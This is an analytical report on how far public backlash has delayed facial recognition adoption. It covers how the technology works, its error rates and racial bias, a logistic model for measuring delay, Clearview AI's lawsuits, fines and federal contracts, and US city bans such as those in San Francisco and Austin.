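# How much public backlash slows contested AI capabilities: the evidence from facial recognition

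## Facial recognition, public backlash and how to measure a delay

Facial recognition software measures how similar two photographs of faces are, to help someone judge whether they show the same person. Woodrow Bledsoe and his colleagues at Panoramic Research began work on it in the mid-1960s, with people marking the landmarks of each face by hand, according to *Facial Recognition Technology* (2024), a survey by the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. Accuracy jumped after 2014, when researchers at Facebook trained a neural network on labelled photographs of 4,030 people. Over the next decade, suppliers largely replaced their older methods with neural networks.

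Organised opposition arrived about five years after the jump. In 2019, San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and two Boston suburbs banned their own governments from using the technology, as The Christian Science Monitor's *Why some cities and states ban facial recognition technology* reported that December. Catherine Crump, who directs a technology law clinic at the University of California, Berkeley, said in the ABA Journal's *As facial recognition software becomes more ubiquitous* that she had never before seen communities put a moratorium on a surveillance technology. Peter Trepp, then head of the facial recognition company FaceFirst, told the same magazine that people had once worried about CCTV and got over it, and that he expected the same with facial recognition, though "it's going to take some time".

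For such a forecast, backlash means only organised public opposition that leads to a ban, lawsuit, fine, cancelled contract or company withdrawal.

### From a face to a score

Facial recognition software works in three steps. First, a detector finds the face in the picture, turns it upright and shrinks it, often to a square 112 pixels wide. Second, a neural network converts the pixels into a list of numbers called a template. The developer has trained this network on photographs labelled by identity, adjusting it until pictures of the same person give similar templates and pictures of different people give dissimilar ones, whatever the light or expression. Third, the software compares two templates and calculates a similarity score.

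The software treats templates as points in space and measures the distance between them. Suppose a template had only three numbers. One photograph of a woman gives (0.2, 0.7, 0.1), a second photograph of her gives (0.3, 0.6, 0.1), and a stranger's gives (0.9, 0.1, 0.4). Her two photographs are 0.14 apart, while the stranger's is 0.97 from her first. Real templates are far longer, but a small distance still becomes a high score. Each vendor has its own scale, and the National Academies warn against reading a score as a probability. A score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of a true match. A low score does not show that two people are different, because a blurred picture of the right person also gets a low score.

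A match threshold is the score that two images must reach before the system reports a match. Raising the threshold reduces false positives, in which the system links two different people, but increases false negatives, in which it misses the right one. The UK National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) reports tests of the software behind the Police National Database, the UK forces' shared store of custody photographs, on about 180,000 reference pictures. With no threshold, the right person came first in 3,510 of 3,513 searches. With a threshold of 0.9, the software found the right person in 91.9% of searches and produced no false positives in 3,914 searches for people absent from the reference set.

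Those were mostly good photographs, but on everyday police images a stricter setting removed far more potential matches. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the National Police Chiefs' Council, which coordinates UK forces, ordered a higher threshold in 2024 after a review found bias in the system. The share of searches with a potential match fell from 56% to 14%. Forces complained of lost leads, and the order lapsed the following month. The drop includes both wrong candidates and correct ones, so we can't tell from it how many good leads forces lost.

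### Unlocking a phone, searching a database, scanning a street

To unlock a phone, facial recognition makes a one-to-one comparison between the face at the camera and the owner's stored template. The owner looks straight at the camera, and a strict threshold keeps strangers out. After a false negative, the owner tries again or types a code. Hardly anyone has campaigned against this use.

Retrospective search tries to identify the person in a photograph, after the event, by comparing it with a database of known faces. The software compares the photograph's template with the stored ones and sorts the results. In criminal investigations it usually runs with no threshold, so it returns a fixed number of lookalikes even when the person is not in the database. A human reviewer then has to reject every wrong face on the list. The National Academies calculate that a reviewer who wrongly accepts only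 1% of non-matching faces will make at least one mistake on a list of 50 with probability 1 − 0.99^50, or about 40%. Even forensic examiners make mistakes. In a 2017 test, 57 of them had three months to judge 20 pairs of photographs, and only 7 got every pair right.

Live facial recognition scans everyone who passes a camera and compares each face with a watchlist, the set of faces the system is looking for. Almost no passers-by are on the list, so even a tiny error rate produces some false alerts. POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, reported in 2026 that London's Metropolitan Police had 2,077 alerts in 2024–25, of which ten were false, and put the false positive rate at 0.0003%. That rate is evidently a share of all faces scanned, or about one in 330,000. As a share of alerts, it was about one in 200. Both rates are low, and each side of the argument can cite the one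 that suits it.

An in-between form lets officers in South Wales and Gwent photograph someone they have stopped and check the face on a phone app.

### Why police want it and why others object

The simplest appeal of facial recognition is that it can give police a lead when they have none. The National Academies describe a heavily blurred photograph for which two algorithms ranked the right person 16th and 42nd in a database of 12 million, high enough for a detective to reach by checking the candidates in order. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, reports in its factsheet *Police use of facial recognition* (2025) that South Wales officers arrested a man within 48 hours of his attack on a woman he had followed off a bus, that forces identified 127 suspects after the riots of August 2024, and that live scanning led police to a missing 14-year-old girl at risk of exploitation. In New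 York, according to research that the ABA Journal cites, the technology led to nearly 3,000 arrests in five and a half years. These cases and totals show what followed a match, but not how many of the same people police would have found anyway, or how much later.

Of the objections to facial recognition, wrongful arrest is the one with named victims. Police in Florida arrested Robert Dillon, a crabber, in August 2024 on suspicion of trying to lure a child at a restaurant more than 300 miles from his home, after a facial recognition search on grainy surveillance pictures returned his face. A restaurant employee had also picked him out of a photo lineup, but this was weak evidence. *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), from the ACLU, the civil liberties group that represents Dillon, explains that a false match usually resembles the culprit, so a witness who compares that face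 with random fillers will tend to choose it. The ACLU knows of 15 such arrests in the United States. In another suit, a Tennessee woman who spent six months in jail alleges that North Dakota police treated a match as sufficient grounds for arrest (McConvey, *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman*, 2026).

Fifteen is small compared with the number of searches, but it is a minimum, because defendants do not always learn that police used the software. A Florida court sentenced Willie Allen Lynch to eight years for selling drugs, and his lawyer found out about the software eight days before the trial. Many forces have rules that treat a match as only a lead, but officers do not always follow them. UK police inspectors found in November 2026 that some investigators did not know that a match was only intelligence, according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective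 Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report. The same month, a federal judge in Kentucky let a wrongful-arrest suit proceed on the ground that the US constitution forbids arrests based on an uncorroborated match, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026).

Error rates also differ by race and sex. When the National Physical Laboratory lowered the threshold to 0.8, searches for people who were not in the database produced a false positive 0.04% of the time for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. The rate was 9.9% for Black women and 0.4% for Black men. At 0.9, there were no false positives for any group, so the size of the bias depends partly on the threshold.

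Campaigners have often cited a different result, the 2018 *Gender Shades* study, in which commercial programs misjudged the sex of up to 35% of African women. Those programs guessed a trait from one face, whereas facial recognition compares two faces. CSIS's *How Does Facial Recognition Work?* notes that popular reporting often confuses the two technologies. Facial recognition also performs unevenly, with false positive rates that can differ between groups by a factor of ten to a thousand, depending on the algorithm. Bad matches have caused harm outside policing too. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* recounts how a US retailer's staff confronted customers over them and searched an 11-year-old girl. Federal regulators then banned the company from using the technology in its stores for five years.

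Better software can reduce both of those problems, but it makes the third one worse. A person in a crowd has always been anonymous to nearly everyone present. A reliable system ends that, especially if it uses a scraped database like the one the company Clearview AI built by copying photographs from public websites without asking. In 2019 Rick Smith, chief executive of the body-camera maker Axon, raised this worry even about a perfectly accurate system, asking whether people wanted "everybody who walks near a police officer" identified and logged. Better accuracy alone will therefore not settle the dispute. Facial recognition is a dual-use capability, meaning that it has both widely accepted and seriously harmful uses, and greater accuracy helps with both.

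### The adoption curve and the delay

New technologies tend to spread slowly at first, then fast, then slowly again as the remaining non-users thin out. Plotted against time, the share of users makes a stretched S. The usual formula for it is the logistic curve:

A(t) = L / (1 + e^(-k(t - m)))

A(t) is the level of adoption at time t, for instance the percentage of police departments that use facial recognition. L is the ceiling that adoption approaches. The midpoint m is when adoption reaches half of L, k sets how steeply adoption rises, and e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718. Adoption grows at the rate kA(1 − A/L). Growth is slow at first because few departments have the tool and can recommend it to others, and it slows again near the ceiling because few are left to persuade. Real adoption is less smooth, since a single grant or state contract can bring in many departments at once.

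Delay is how much later a level of use is reached than it would have been without the backlash. On the graph it is the horizontal distance between two curves, the actual one and the one without backlash, measured at a chosen height. Solving the formula for time gives the moment at which adoption reaches a level a:

t(a) = m + ln(a / (L − a)) / k

Without backlash, 80% of departments in a hypothetical country would eventually adopt facial recognition, with a midpoint in year 10 and a growth rate of k = 0.5. Protests and lawsuits delay the midpoint to year 12 and reduce k to 0.4, but don't change the 80% ceiling.

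| Share of departments | Year reached without backlash | Year reached with backlash | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 7.8 | 9.3 | 1.5 years |
| 40% | 10.0 | 12.0 | 2.0 years |
| 60% | 12.2 | 14.7 | 2.5 years |

So a delay should be stated together with the level at which it is measured. Here, the backlash caused a two-year delay only at the 40% level. The vertical gap between the curves is easier to see, but it is a poor substitute for the delay. It shrinks from 15 percentage points in year 10 to less than half a point by year 25, because both curves have nearly reached the ceiling. Someone who looked only at year 25 would conclude that the backlash had no effect. Opposition can also lower the ceiling, L. If L fell to 50%, the country would never reach 60%, so the delay at that level would be infinite.

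### Why a four-year ban is not a four-year delay

News reports and statute books record restrictions and their reversals, not the delay itself. A restriction is any rule or decision that stops or limits use. A ban has no end date, while a moratorium does. A reversal is the repeal, expiry or weakening of a restriction so that use may resume. The pause length is the time from the start of a restriction to its reversal. It can be very different from the delay, though people are tempted to use it as the delay because anyone can look it up. Some invented cases, each with a four-year ban, show how much the two can differ.

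In the first city, detectives run 1,000 searches a year when the ban begins, and that number would otherwise have grown by 200 a year. They start sending photographs to the county sheriff, whom the ban doesn't cover, and total searches run only 5% below what they would have been without the ban. The city reaches 1,200 searches a year about four months late. Leakage is use that continues despite a restriction, for example through another agency, and here it offsets nearly all of the ban's effect.

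The second city bans a tool that its police do not yet want and would not have bought before year five. The council repeals the ban in year four and the police buy the tool in year five, so the delay is zero. In a real case from 2019, councillors in Springfield, Massachusetts, moved to block facial recognition, and the police there said they had no plans to deploy it.

Now suppose a third city's police are one year from switching the system on when the ban arrives, and their supplier gives up police work altogether. After the repeal in year four, the department has to find another vendor, run a tender, test the product and train staff, so it goes live in year seven. The delay is six years, two more than the ban lasted. If a rival had stepped in at once, the department might have gone live on the day of the repeal, three years late. Replacing a withdrawn supplier or tool with another that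 does the same job is called substitution, and the replacement need not use faces. Frank Pasquale, a law professor interviewed by the ABA Journal, pointed to systems that recognise people by their gait or heartbeat, which could serve the same purpose under a ban on facial recognition.

### Restrictions that have not ended

Many restrictions are still in force, so their full length is not yet known. Statisticians call such cases censored. Leaving them out biases the estimate towards short pauses, because the restrictions that have already ended are disproportionately those that ended quickly.

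Suppose that five cities pass bans. Three repeal them after one, two and three years, and the other two bans are still in force after six and seven. The finished bans lasted two years on average. Counting the other two as if they ended today raises the average to 3.8 years, which is still too low because both will continue. The data do show that two of the five bans lasted at least six years. The first US city bans date from 2019, so by December 2026 no finished city ban can have lasted much more than seven and a half years, however durable such bans turn out to be.

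### The curve that nobody observes

All of these calculations need two curves for the same police departments in the same years, one with the backlash and one without it. Only the first can be observed.

One stand-in for adoption without the backlash is a set of similar places that passed no restriction. But cities that ban a technology probably differ from the rest in how much their police wanted it, and when a national supplier withdraws, the comparison cities lose it too. Another stand-in is the trend from before the opposition began, extended forward, but early data barely constrain that projection. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 80%, a midpoint in year 10 and a growth rate of 0.5 per year reaches 3.8% in year 4. One with the same growth rate, a ceiling of 40% and a midpoint in year 8.6 reaches 3.6%. No survey of police departments could distinguish the two at that point, yet they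 end 40 percentage points apart.

Slow adoption also has causes unrelated to protest. Orlando's police began testing Amazon's facial recognition service in 2017, and the relationship ended in 2019. That was the year of the first bans, but the ABA Journal attributes the ending to technical problems. The city's cameras did not work with the software, and its network was too slow. A 2018 trial on a New York bridge failed to detect a single face within acceptable limits. Some departments would also have waited simply because the products were improving. In the tests that the National Academies cite, one developer's rate of missed matches fell by about half each year from 2017, so a department that waited three years could expect roughly an eighth of the misses.

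Any error in the unseen curve produces an equal error in the estimated delay. If its midpoint in the invented country is moved from year 10 to year 11, the estimated delay at the 40% level drops from two years to one, even though the police have done nothing differently.

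## Clearview AI: a database of scraped photographs

Before Clearview AI, police usually searched for an unknown face among mugshots or driving-licence photographs. Clearview, a New York company, offered them a database of billions of pictures copied from the public internet. Since 2020 it has faced lawsuits, fines, local bans and demands from large websites to stop copying their pictures. Amazon and Microsoft withheld their own products from police in 2020, but Clearview stayed in the market. Its history shows how opposition affects a supplier that won't withdraw voluntarily.

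### Faces from the public web

The company began in 2017 as SmartCheckr, a tool for tracking people across social networks, according to BuzzFeed News. A year later it turned to facial recognition, with money from Peter Thiel, then a Facebook board member. When an officer uploads a picture of a stranger, Clearview returns matching photographs from its scraped database, each with a link to its source page. Hamilton, in *In re Clearview AI* (2026), a US appeals court ruling on a class action against the company, points out that those pages can reveal a person's relationships, politics and religion as well as their name.

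A mugshot database contains only people police have already booked, whereas Clearview can find almost anyone with a photograph online. This can also help defendants. Florida prosecutors charged Andrew Conlyn with vehicular homicide over a crash in which he said he was the passenger. His lawyers had a body-camera image of a passer-by who had pulled him from the wreck and left without giving a statement. Clearview found the man in seconds, according to the BBC's *Clearview AI used nearly 1m times by US police*, and prosecutors dropped the charges after he confirmed Conlyn's account.

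BuzzFeed News considered Clearview's scraping more novel than its matching software, because no other company had been willing to do it. Facebook, LinkedIn, Google and Twitter sent letters demanding that Clearview stop, saying it was breaking their terms of service, but the database kept growing. Hoan Ton-That, Clearview's co-founder and then chief executive, compared the company to a search engine and argued that the US constitution's protection of free speech covered its work.

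### Free trials for individual officers

Clearview gave its product to individual police officers in the hope that they would persuade their departments to pay, as software companies such as Slack and Dropbox often do with employees. It offered free trials, usually 30 days of unlimited searches, to seemingly anyone with a police or government email address, and encouraged them to try it on friends and relatives. "It only takes one minute to install and you can start searching immediately," the company wrote to police in Lakeland, Florida, in November 2019. Between summer 2019 and February 2020, officers could use it without a superior's approval or a case number.

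The best evidence of how widely public bodies used Clearview is a set of search records that a confidential source gave to BuzzFeed News. The records cover 2018 to February 2020 and list 1,803 publicly funded US bodies, more than 7,000 users and almost 340,000 searches. A body is listed if at least one person there ran at least one search. New York's police ran the most searches, over 11,000, but the list also includes Washington state's Department of Fish and Wildlife and a few schools.

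Clearview neither confirmed nor disputed the records. The reporters contacted all the organizations on the list. Of these, 337 confirmed that employees had tested or worked with the software, 210 denied it, and 1,159 did not answer the question. The denials deserve little weight, because another 69 organizations denied any use at first and then found some after looking harder.

Many police chiefs did not know that their officers were using Clearview. A captain in Chula Vista, California, insisted that officers could not sign up on their own, then discovered that several had done so in 2019 to investigate threats against schools. Police in Tacoma, Washington, had also denied any use, but one officer had run nearly 800 searches. In Los Angeles, more than 25 officers and investigators had run nearly 475 searches without authorisation, and the department banned commercial facial recognition in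 November 2020 after reporters asked about it. The council of Alameda, California, banned the technology in December 2019, but officers went on using Clearview until at least February 2020. The ban was hard to enforce because council members did not know that police had the tool.

Some of the limits on Clearview's spread had nothing to do with protest. Police departments often tried the service without going on to buy it. Two officers in Leawood, Kansas, ran 50 searches before their department decided against buying it. The police chief of Wilson's Mills, North Carolina, searched for two people he knew and found neither. Fort Wayne, Indiana, paid $4,000 for a year, but a lieutenant there said that footage from ordinary crimes was often too poor to give a match.

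### The exposure and the months that followed

The New York Times exposed Clearview in January 2020, partly using police records that the public records site MuckRock and the campaign group Open The Government had obtained. New Jersey banned its police from using the software that month. In late February, hackers stole the company's client list and Apple removed its app from the App Store, as Fortune (2020) reported. Documents that BuzzFeed News obtained showed users in more than 2,200 police departments, government agencies and companies across 27 countries. The companies included retailers such as Macy's, a paying customer that had run more than 6,000 searches, and Kohl's, which had run more than 2,000, according to Techdirt's *Documents Show Clearview Is Selling Facial Recognition Tech To Retailers, Fitness Centers* (2020).

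After March 2020, Clearview required a superior's approval for free trials and an administrator to monitor use. The ACLU sued the company in Illinois in May, and Vermont's attorney general sued separately. A judicial panel combined eleven class actions by other plaintiffs in a federal court in Chicago.

Utah's Department of Public Safety considered Clearview's software but decided against it, because the company would not explain where its pictures came from and residents objected to police searching their photographs. Utah's legislature then passed a bill that stopped state agencies from accepting free trials. In Virginia, police use of Clearview led to a ban on local police use of facial recognition. But federal immigration police paid Clearview $224,000 on 12 August 2020, seven months after the exposure, according to Biometric Update's *Clearview AI wins biometrics contract with U.S. Immigration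 and Customs Enforcement*.

### Agencies, searches and images

Most of the published growth figures come from Clearview itself. Ton-That gave the 2023 totals to the BBC and the 2024 totals to the trade publication Biometric Update, which reported them in *Clearview facial recognition searches double, database reaches 50B images*. The latest image count comes from the company description on Biometric Update's profile page, *Clearview AI*.

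| Date | Figure | Who supplied it | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2019 | About 200 agencies | Atlanta police record, published by MuckRock | Agencies said to use the system |
| January 2020 | Over 600 agencies, 3 billion images | Clearview | Police customers, as the company described them |
| February 2020 | 1,803 US public bodies, almost 340,000 searches | Confidential source, analysed by BuzzFeed News | Any body with at least one search, trials included |
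| By March 2021 | 2,400 agencies, then 3,100 | Clearview | Agencies that had ever used the software |
| March 2023 | Nearly 1 million searches, 30 billion images | Ton-That, to the BBC | Running total of US police searches |
| November 2023 | 40 billion images | Ton-That | Pictures in the database |
| June 2024 | 2 million searches, 50 billion images | Ton-That, to Biometric Update | Running total of police searches |
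| February 2026 | Over 60 billion images | Clearview's advertising | Pictures in the database |
| November 2026 | Over 70 billion images | Clearview's description of itself | Pictures in the database |

The agency figures can't be read as a trend because they count different things. The number rose ninefold between August 2019 and February 2020, but the earlier figure covered agencies said to use the system, while the later one included any agency where one person had tried it once. A count of agencies that have ever used the software also can't fall, even if most of them stop. In 2023 Ton-That said hundreds of US police forces were using it, far fewer than the 3,100 he had claimed two years earlier. The most likely explanation is that most of the 3,100 had only tried it.

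The search totals are more useful because they measure activity. *Law enforcement searches of Clearview AI facial recognition doubled in past year* reports two million searches, which appears to be a running total rather than a single year's count, since the earlier figure of one million was a running total. If so, police ran about 660,000 searches in the 37 months from February 2020 to March 2023, or 18,000 a month, and about a million over the next 15 months, or 67,000 a month. Use grew slowly at first after the exposure, then nearly four times as fast. These estimates rest on round numbers from a company with a product to sell, and on leaked records for the starting point.

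The number of images has grown more than twentyfold since 2020. It determines how many people the software can find, but it doesn't measure how often officers run searches.

### The Illinois settlement closed the private market

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act requires private companies to get consent before they collect someone's face template. The person affected can claim $1,000 for a negligent violation and $5,000 for a reckless or intentional one. One negligent violation for each of a million residents would cost a billion dollars, far more than Clearview could pay.

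In May 2022 the company settled with the ACLU. It accepted a permanent court order against giving private parties access to the database unless it complied with the Illinois law, and it had to let Illinois residents opt out. The exemption for police remained in place. Hamilton writes that since then, if not earlier, Clearview's only customers have been federal and state agencies and their contractors. No other penalty has changed the business as much. Stores in most of the United States can no longer use Clearview's scraped photographs to identify shoplifters, as they could in 2019.

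Clearview has also extended the opt-out to other states, or stopped doing business in them, when new biometric privacy laws required it. California and Virginia have such laws. New York's senate passed a biometric privacy bill in June 2026, but Clearview had not extended the opt-out there by the July appeals ruling.

### A share of the company for the people in its database

The federal class action covered nearly everyone in the United States whose face appears online. The plaintiffs had a strong claim under the Illinois law and weaker ones elsewhere, but Clearview had little money. The mediator, a retired judge, told the court that the company could not pay a judgment even in the tens of millions of dollars. If the plaintiffs had won at trial, Clearview might have gone bankrupt before it paid anyone.

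The lawyers instead negotiated a payment equivalent to a 23% stake in Clearview, due if the company sold itself, merged or listed on a stock exchange. The stake was worth about $52 million, based on the company's January 2024 valuation of about $225 million. If none of these events happened, a court-appointed official could sell the stake or demand 17% of Clearview's revenue since the settlement's approval. Clearview accepted no new limits on its business. All eight original class representatives refused the deal, and the lead lawyers replaced them.

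Public Citizen, which represented two objectors, argued that the deal made class members endorse the activity they had sued over, since they would earn more if Clearview sold more searches. A judge approved the settlement in March 2025, but the appeals court threw out that approval on 13 July 2026. Hamilton found nothing inherently wrong with paying the class in equity or leaving Clearview's business unchanged, but upheld the objectors' other complaint, about how the lawyers had divided the money. Each Illinois resident would get ten shares of the fund, residents of California, New York and Virginia would get five each, and everyone else would get one, but nobody in the negotiations had represented only the people who got one. The parties could fix that and return with a similar deal.

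The litigation still hurt Clearview. In a court memo quoted by Biometric Update, the lawyers wrote that the company had depended on investors' capital and government contracts that "had dried up during the litigation". They had a reason to emphasise its lack of money, since they were asking a judge to accept equity instead of cash. Clearview also kept some government business, as Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) bought licences in both 2020 and 2021. Still, fewer sales between 2020 and 2022 would fit the slow growth in searches over roughly the same years.

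### Canada and Europe

Clearview stopped offering its service in Canada in July 2020, while privacy regulators there were investigating it, and has stayed out for more than six years. British Columbia's appeal court confirmed in February 2026 that the company's collection of face data had broken the province's privacy law.

The European fines were large but hard to enforce. Italy, Greece and France each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022. France imposed another €5.2 million in 2023 because the company had not shown that it had obeyed the first decision, and the Netherlands fined it €30.5 million in 2024. Clearview said that it had no office or customers in the EU and that the Dutch decision was unenforceable. It is unclear whether Clearview has paid any of these fines. The EU has since banned the untargeted scraping of faces to build recognition databases.

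The British case has gone furthest in testing whether such a fine can bind a company abroad. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK data protection regulator, fined Clearview £7.5 million in May 2022 and issued an enforcement notice. A tribunal ruled in 2023 that the ICO had no jurisdiction. In October 2025 a higher tribunal ruled that it did and sent the case back for a decision on the fine itself, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). Clearview then appealed, and the Court of Appeal scheduled the hearing for 19 to 21 October 2026.

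UK data protection law reaches a foreign company if its use of personal data relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. Clearview denies that it monitors anyone and argues that the law does not cover work done for foreign governments. The campaign group Privacy International, which intervened on the regulator's side, replied that only states can claim such protection, not the private companies they hire (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). Even if the regulator wins, the original tribunal must still decide whether the fine was justified, so the case was far from over more than four years after the penalty.

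The fine may matter less than the deletion order that could come with it. Clearview argues that having to delete data could end its business, according to *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026). The company has reason to exaggerate this threat in court, but the claim is plausible because photographs from the web rarely come with information about which country the people in them live in.

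### Federal contracts in 2025 and 2026

While those cases continued, US federal agencies bought more of Clearview's technology. ICE is the largest buyer, and Biometric Update's *ICE awards Clearview AI $9.2M facial recognition contract* lists its orders since 2020. Biometric Update's *CBP embeds Clearview AI into tactical targeting operations* gives the figures for Customs and Border Protection. Poulson's *Green Berets are now using Clearview AI's facial recognition* and *CIA-linked private intel firm resold Clearview AI licenses to U.S. Special Forces* give those for the Army's special forces command.

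| Date | Buyer | Value | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2020 | ICE | $224,000 | Child exploitation cases |
| 2021 | ICE | $2.3 million | Three years, agency-wide licence |
| March 2025 | Army special forces | $75,000 | First contract with this command |
| June 2025 | Border protection | $45,000 | Two orders, for the Spokane and Yuma sectors |
| September 2025 | ICE | $3.75 million, up to $9.2 million | Child exploitation and assaults on officers |
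| February 2026 | Border protection | $225,000 | 15 one-year licences for intelligence staff |
| March 2026 | Army special forces | $78,750 | Five one-year licences, bought through a reseller |

ICE accounts for about nine-tenths of the money committed in 2025 and 2026. Its spending rose from roughly $770,000 a year under the 2021 contract to $3.75 million for the first year of the new one. The other orders are small. Customs and Border Protection pays $15,000 each for 15 licences, very few for an agency of its size. *Clearview AI operational at BIA months before new facial recognition procurement* (Kimery, 2026) describes a similarly modest request for six accounts at the Bureau of Indian Affairs, for missing-person cases.

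ICE and the Army both justified buying from Clearview without open competition. ICE cited "unique proprietary capabilities". According to an Army memorandum quoted by Biometric Update, the military could not "rapidly analyze vast amounts of facial data" without Clearview. Officials have to make such claims to avoid a tender, so the claims are weak evidence that Clearview has no substitute. But a law-abiding rival would find its database of scraped photographs hard to copy, and the legal risk Clearview took probably deters competitors.

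The uses of Clearview have widened as the budget has grown. ICE's first contract covered child exploitation, and the 2025 contract added assaults on officers. Court records that emerged in summer 2026 show that ICE investigators also used Clearview to surveil protests. The border agency says in an official inventory of AI tools that it takes no enforcement action based on a Clearview lead alone, according to FedScoop's *CBP to strengthen 'tactical targeting,' 'counter-network analysis' with Clearview AI*. In early 2026, members of Congress introduced a bill to ban both agencies from using facial recognition.

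Border protection employees had already registered more than 270 accounts and run nearly 7,500 searches by February 2020, without a contract. The agency's first listed orders came more than five years later. The backlash may have contributed to that gap. Doubts about accuracy may have too, since the agency had to tune the software in 2025 to reduce misidentification.

### Free advertising or a smaller market

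The timing suggests that Clearview's growth did not come from the backlash and its lawsuits alerting more detectives to a tool that could name almost anyone. The company's count of agencies rose from 600 at the moment of exposure to 3,100 fourteen months later, but most of that growth had already happened, or was happening, through free trials, since 1,803 public bodies had run searches by February 2020. Officers who told BuzzFeed News how they found the software mentioned a colleague's recommendation or a police website. If publicity had driven demand, searches should also have surged in 2020 and 2021, when coverage was heaviest, but the fast growth came after March 2023.

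The evidence better supports the other reading, that the backlash confined Clearview to government customers in fewer countries. A court order closed most of the US private market, and the company left Canada. The first restriction has lasted more than four years and the second more than six. Both are still in place, so they are censored cases, whose full duration is unknown. But Clearview has not retreated everywhere. By 2024 it had a sales team for Latin America, and in 2026 the US State Department moved to buy licences for Colombia's police.

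For US police, the one group the settlement exempted, the search totals allow a rough estimate of the delay in reaching one million searches. Clearview reached that total in about March 2023. If nearly all of the 340,000 early searches took place during the eight months of unchecked trials, police were running 42,500 a month when the story broke. At that pace they would have reached a million in about June 2021, so the delay was about 21 months. If they instead spread those searches evenly from the start of 2018, the pace was only 13,000 a month. They would then have reached a million in 2024, later than the actual date, so there was no delay.

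The higher pace is probably closer to the truth, because trials were spreading quickly in late 2019. But trials expire, and a search for a cousin's face does not show that a department needs the tool, so the pace might have dropped even without a scandal. It might also have kept climbing, which would make the delay longer than 21 months. A delay of up to about two years is a reasonable guess for US police, and the monthly pace since 2023 suggests that the delay did not last.

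The restrictions have mainly limited who may search the database, and have done much less to protect the people whose photographs are in it. A British shop cannot use Clearview to look up a Londoner's holiday photographs, but an American immigration officer can, unless the UK regulator wins its case and can enforce the result.

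## City bans in San Francisco and Austin, and the searches that continued

A city ban forbids the city's own staff to use facial recognition from any supplier, so it restricts a buyer, whereas the lawsuits against Clearview AI put pressure on a seller. San Francisco passed the first such ban in the United States on 14 May 2019 (Fortune, 2019). The city's police had stopped testing the technology in 2017, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Use of facial recognition technology banned in San Francisco*, so the ban mostly blocked a tool they might have adopted later.

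### What San Francisco prohibited

San Francisco's ban is part of a wider ordinance on surveillance technology. For most equipment, such as licence plate readers, a city department needs a policy approved by the Board of Supervisors, the city's council. Departments cannot get this approval for facial recognition, because the San Francisco Administrative Code makes it unlawful for them to "obtain, retain, access, or use" the technology or information that comes from it. Without the rule on information, a detective could ask a neighbouring force to run the search.

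San Francisco's ban covers both retrospective search and live facial recognition. Its definition is broad enough to include unlocking a phone with one's face, a feature on many city employees' phones. In December 2019 the Board of Supervisors reworded the ban to refer to city-issued software and devices. The code now lets departments own products with built-in facial recognition if they need them for another purpose and don't use the feature.

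San Francisco's ordinance binds only city departments, not businesses, private individuals or federal agencies. It also excludes the federally regulated parts of the airport and port. The district attorney and the sheriff are partly exempt too, because California law stops cities from obstructing their investigations. Either office can exempt a technology by certifying in writing that compliance would interfere with its investigations. *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology* (2025), an audit by the San Francisco Controller's Office, lists facial recognition software as exempt for both offices.

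Police may also use a facial recognition result that another agency sends them, as long as they did not ask for it and they log it in their surveillance report. The ordinance relies on lawsuits for enforcement. Someone who believes a department has broken the rules must notify the city and give it 30 days to fix the problem before suing. The auditors found that no city body had the job of checking compliance.

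### Austin's resolution

Austin City Council acted on 11 June 2020, 17 days after a Minneapolis police officer murdered George Floyd. Its *Resolution No. 20200611-095* (2020) also restricted tear gas, chokeholds and no-knock warrants. Local groups had discussed such reforms for years, but "the outcry was so great in that moment", Chris Harris of the Austin Justice Coalition, a civil rights group, later told The Washington Post.

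Austin's resolution bars the city from using facial recognition, or information from it, for criminal investigation, law enforcement or surveillance. It also bars private companies from using the technology on city property, which San Francisco's ordinance does not do. Police can get an exception for an "imminent threat or danger", but the city manager must approve it and promptly tell the council and the public.

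As written, Austin's measure is at least as strict as San Francisco's ban. It is legally weaker because it sets city policy and directs the city manager to revise police rules to match, but gives residents no right to sue.

### The wave of bans, and where it stopped

At least 24 US cities and counties banned or suspended their own use of facial recognition between 2019 and 2023, 18 of them by the end of 2020.

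| Year passed | Cities and counties | Known changes by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | San Francisco, Oakland, Berkeley and Alameda, California; Somerville, Brookline and Northampton, Massachusetts | San Francisco weakened its ban in 2024 |
| 2020 | Boston, Cambridge and Easthampton, Massachusetts; Santa Cruz, California; Austin, Texas; Portland, Maine; Portland, Oregon; Jackson, Mississippi; Pittsburgh, Pennsylvania; Madison, Wisconsin; New Orleans, Louisiana | New Orleans weakened its ban in 2022 |
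| 2021 | Minneapolis, Minnesota; Teaneck, New Jersey; King County and Bellingham, Washington; Baltimore, Maryland | Baltimore's moratorium expired at the end of 2022 |
| 2023 | Anchorage, Alaska | None known |

The other 21 bans are presumably still in force, since no repeal is known. Checking each city's current code would be stronger evidence, because a small town could change its rules without national coverage.

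Published totals are slightly lower. The Markup (2021), a technology news site, examined 17 bans in January 2021. EFF, a digital rights group, counted at least 16 municipalities that had followed San Francisco within three years. In 2024 the Security Industry Association, a trade group, put the total at 21 cities or counties, plus the state of Vermont. The lists probably differ in whether they include moratoriums, council policies and bans with large exceptions. Minneapolis's ban, for example, lets departments apply for permission to use the technology, according to Digital Watch's *Minneapolis City Council bans use of facial recognition technology*.

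New city bans became rare after 2021. Cities passed 23 from 2019 through 2021 but only one in the next two years, approved by Anchorage's assembly in April 2023, so the claim that no city passed a ban in 2022 or 2023 is slightly off. Nearly all the 2020 bans came in the seven months after George Floyd's death, and the pace fell as the movement that followed lost strength. By May 2022, Biometric Update was reporting that a growing number of bans had been overturned.

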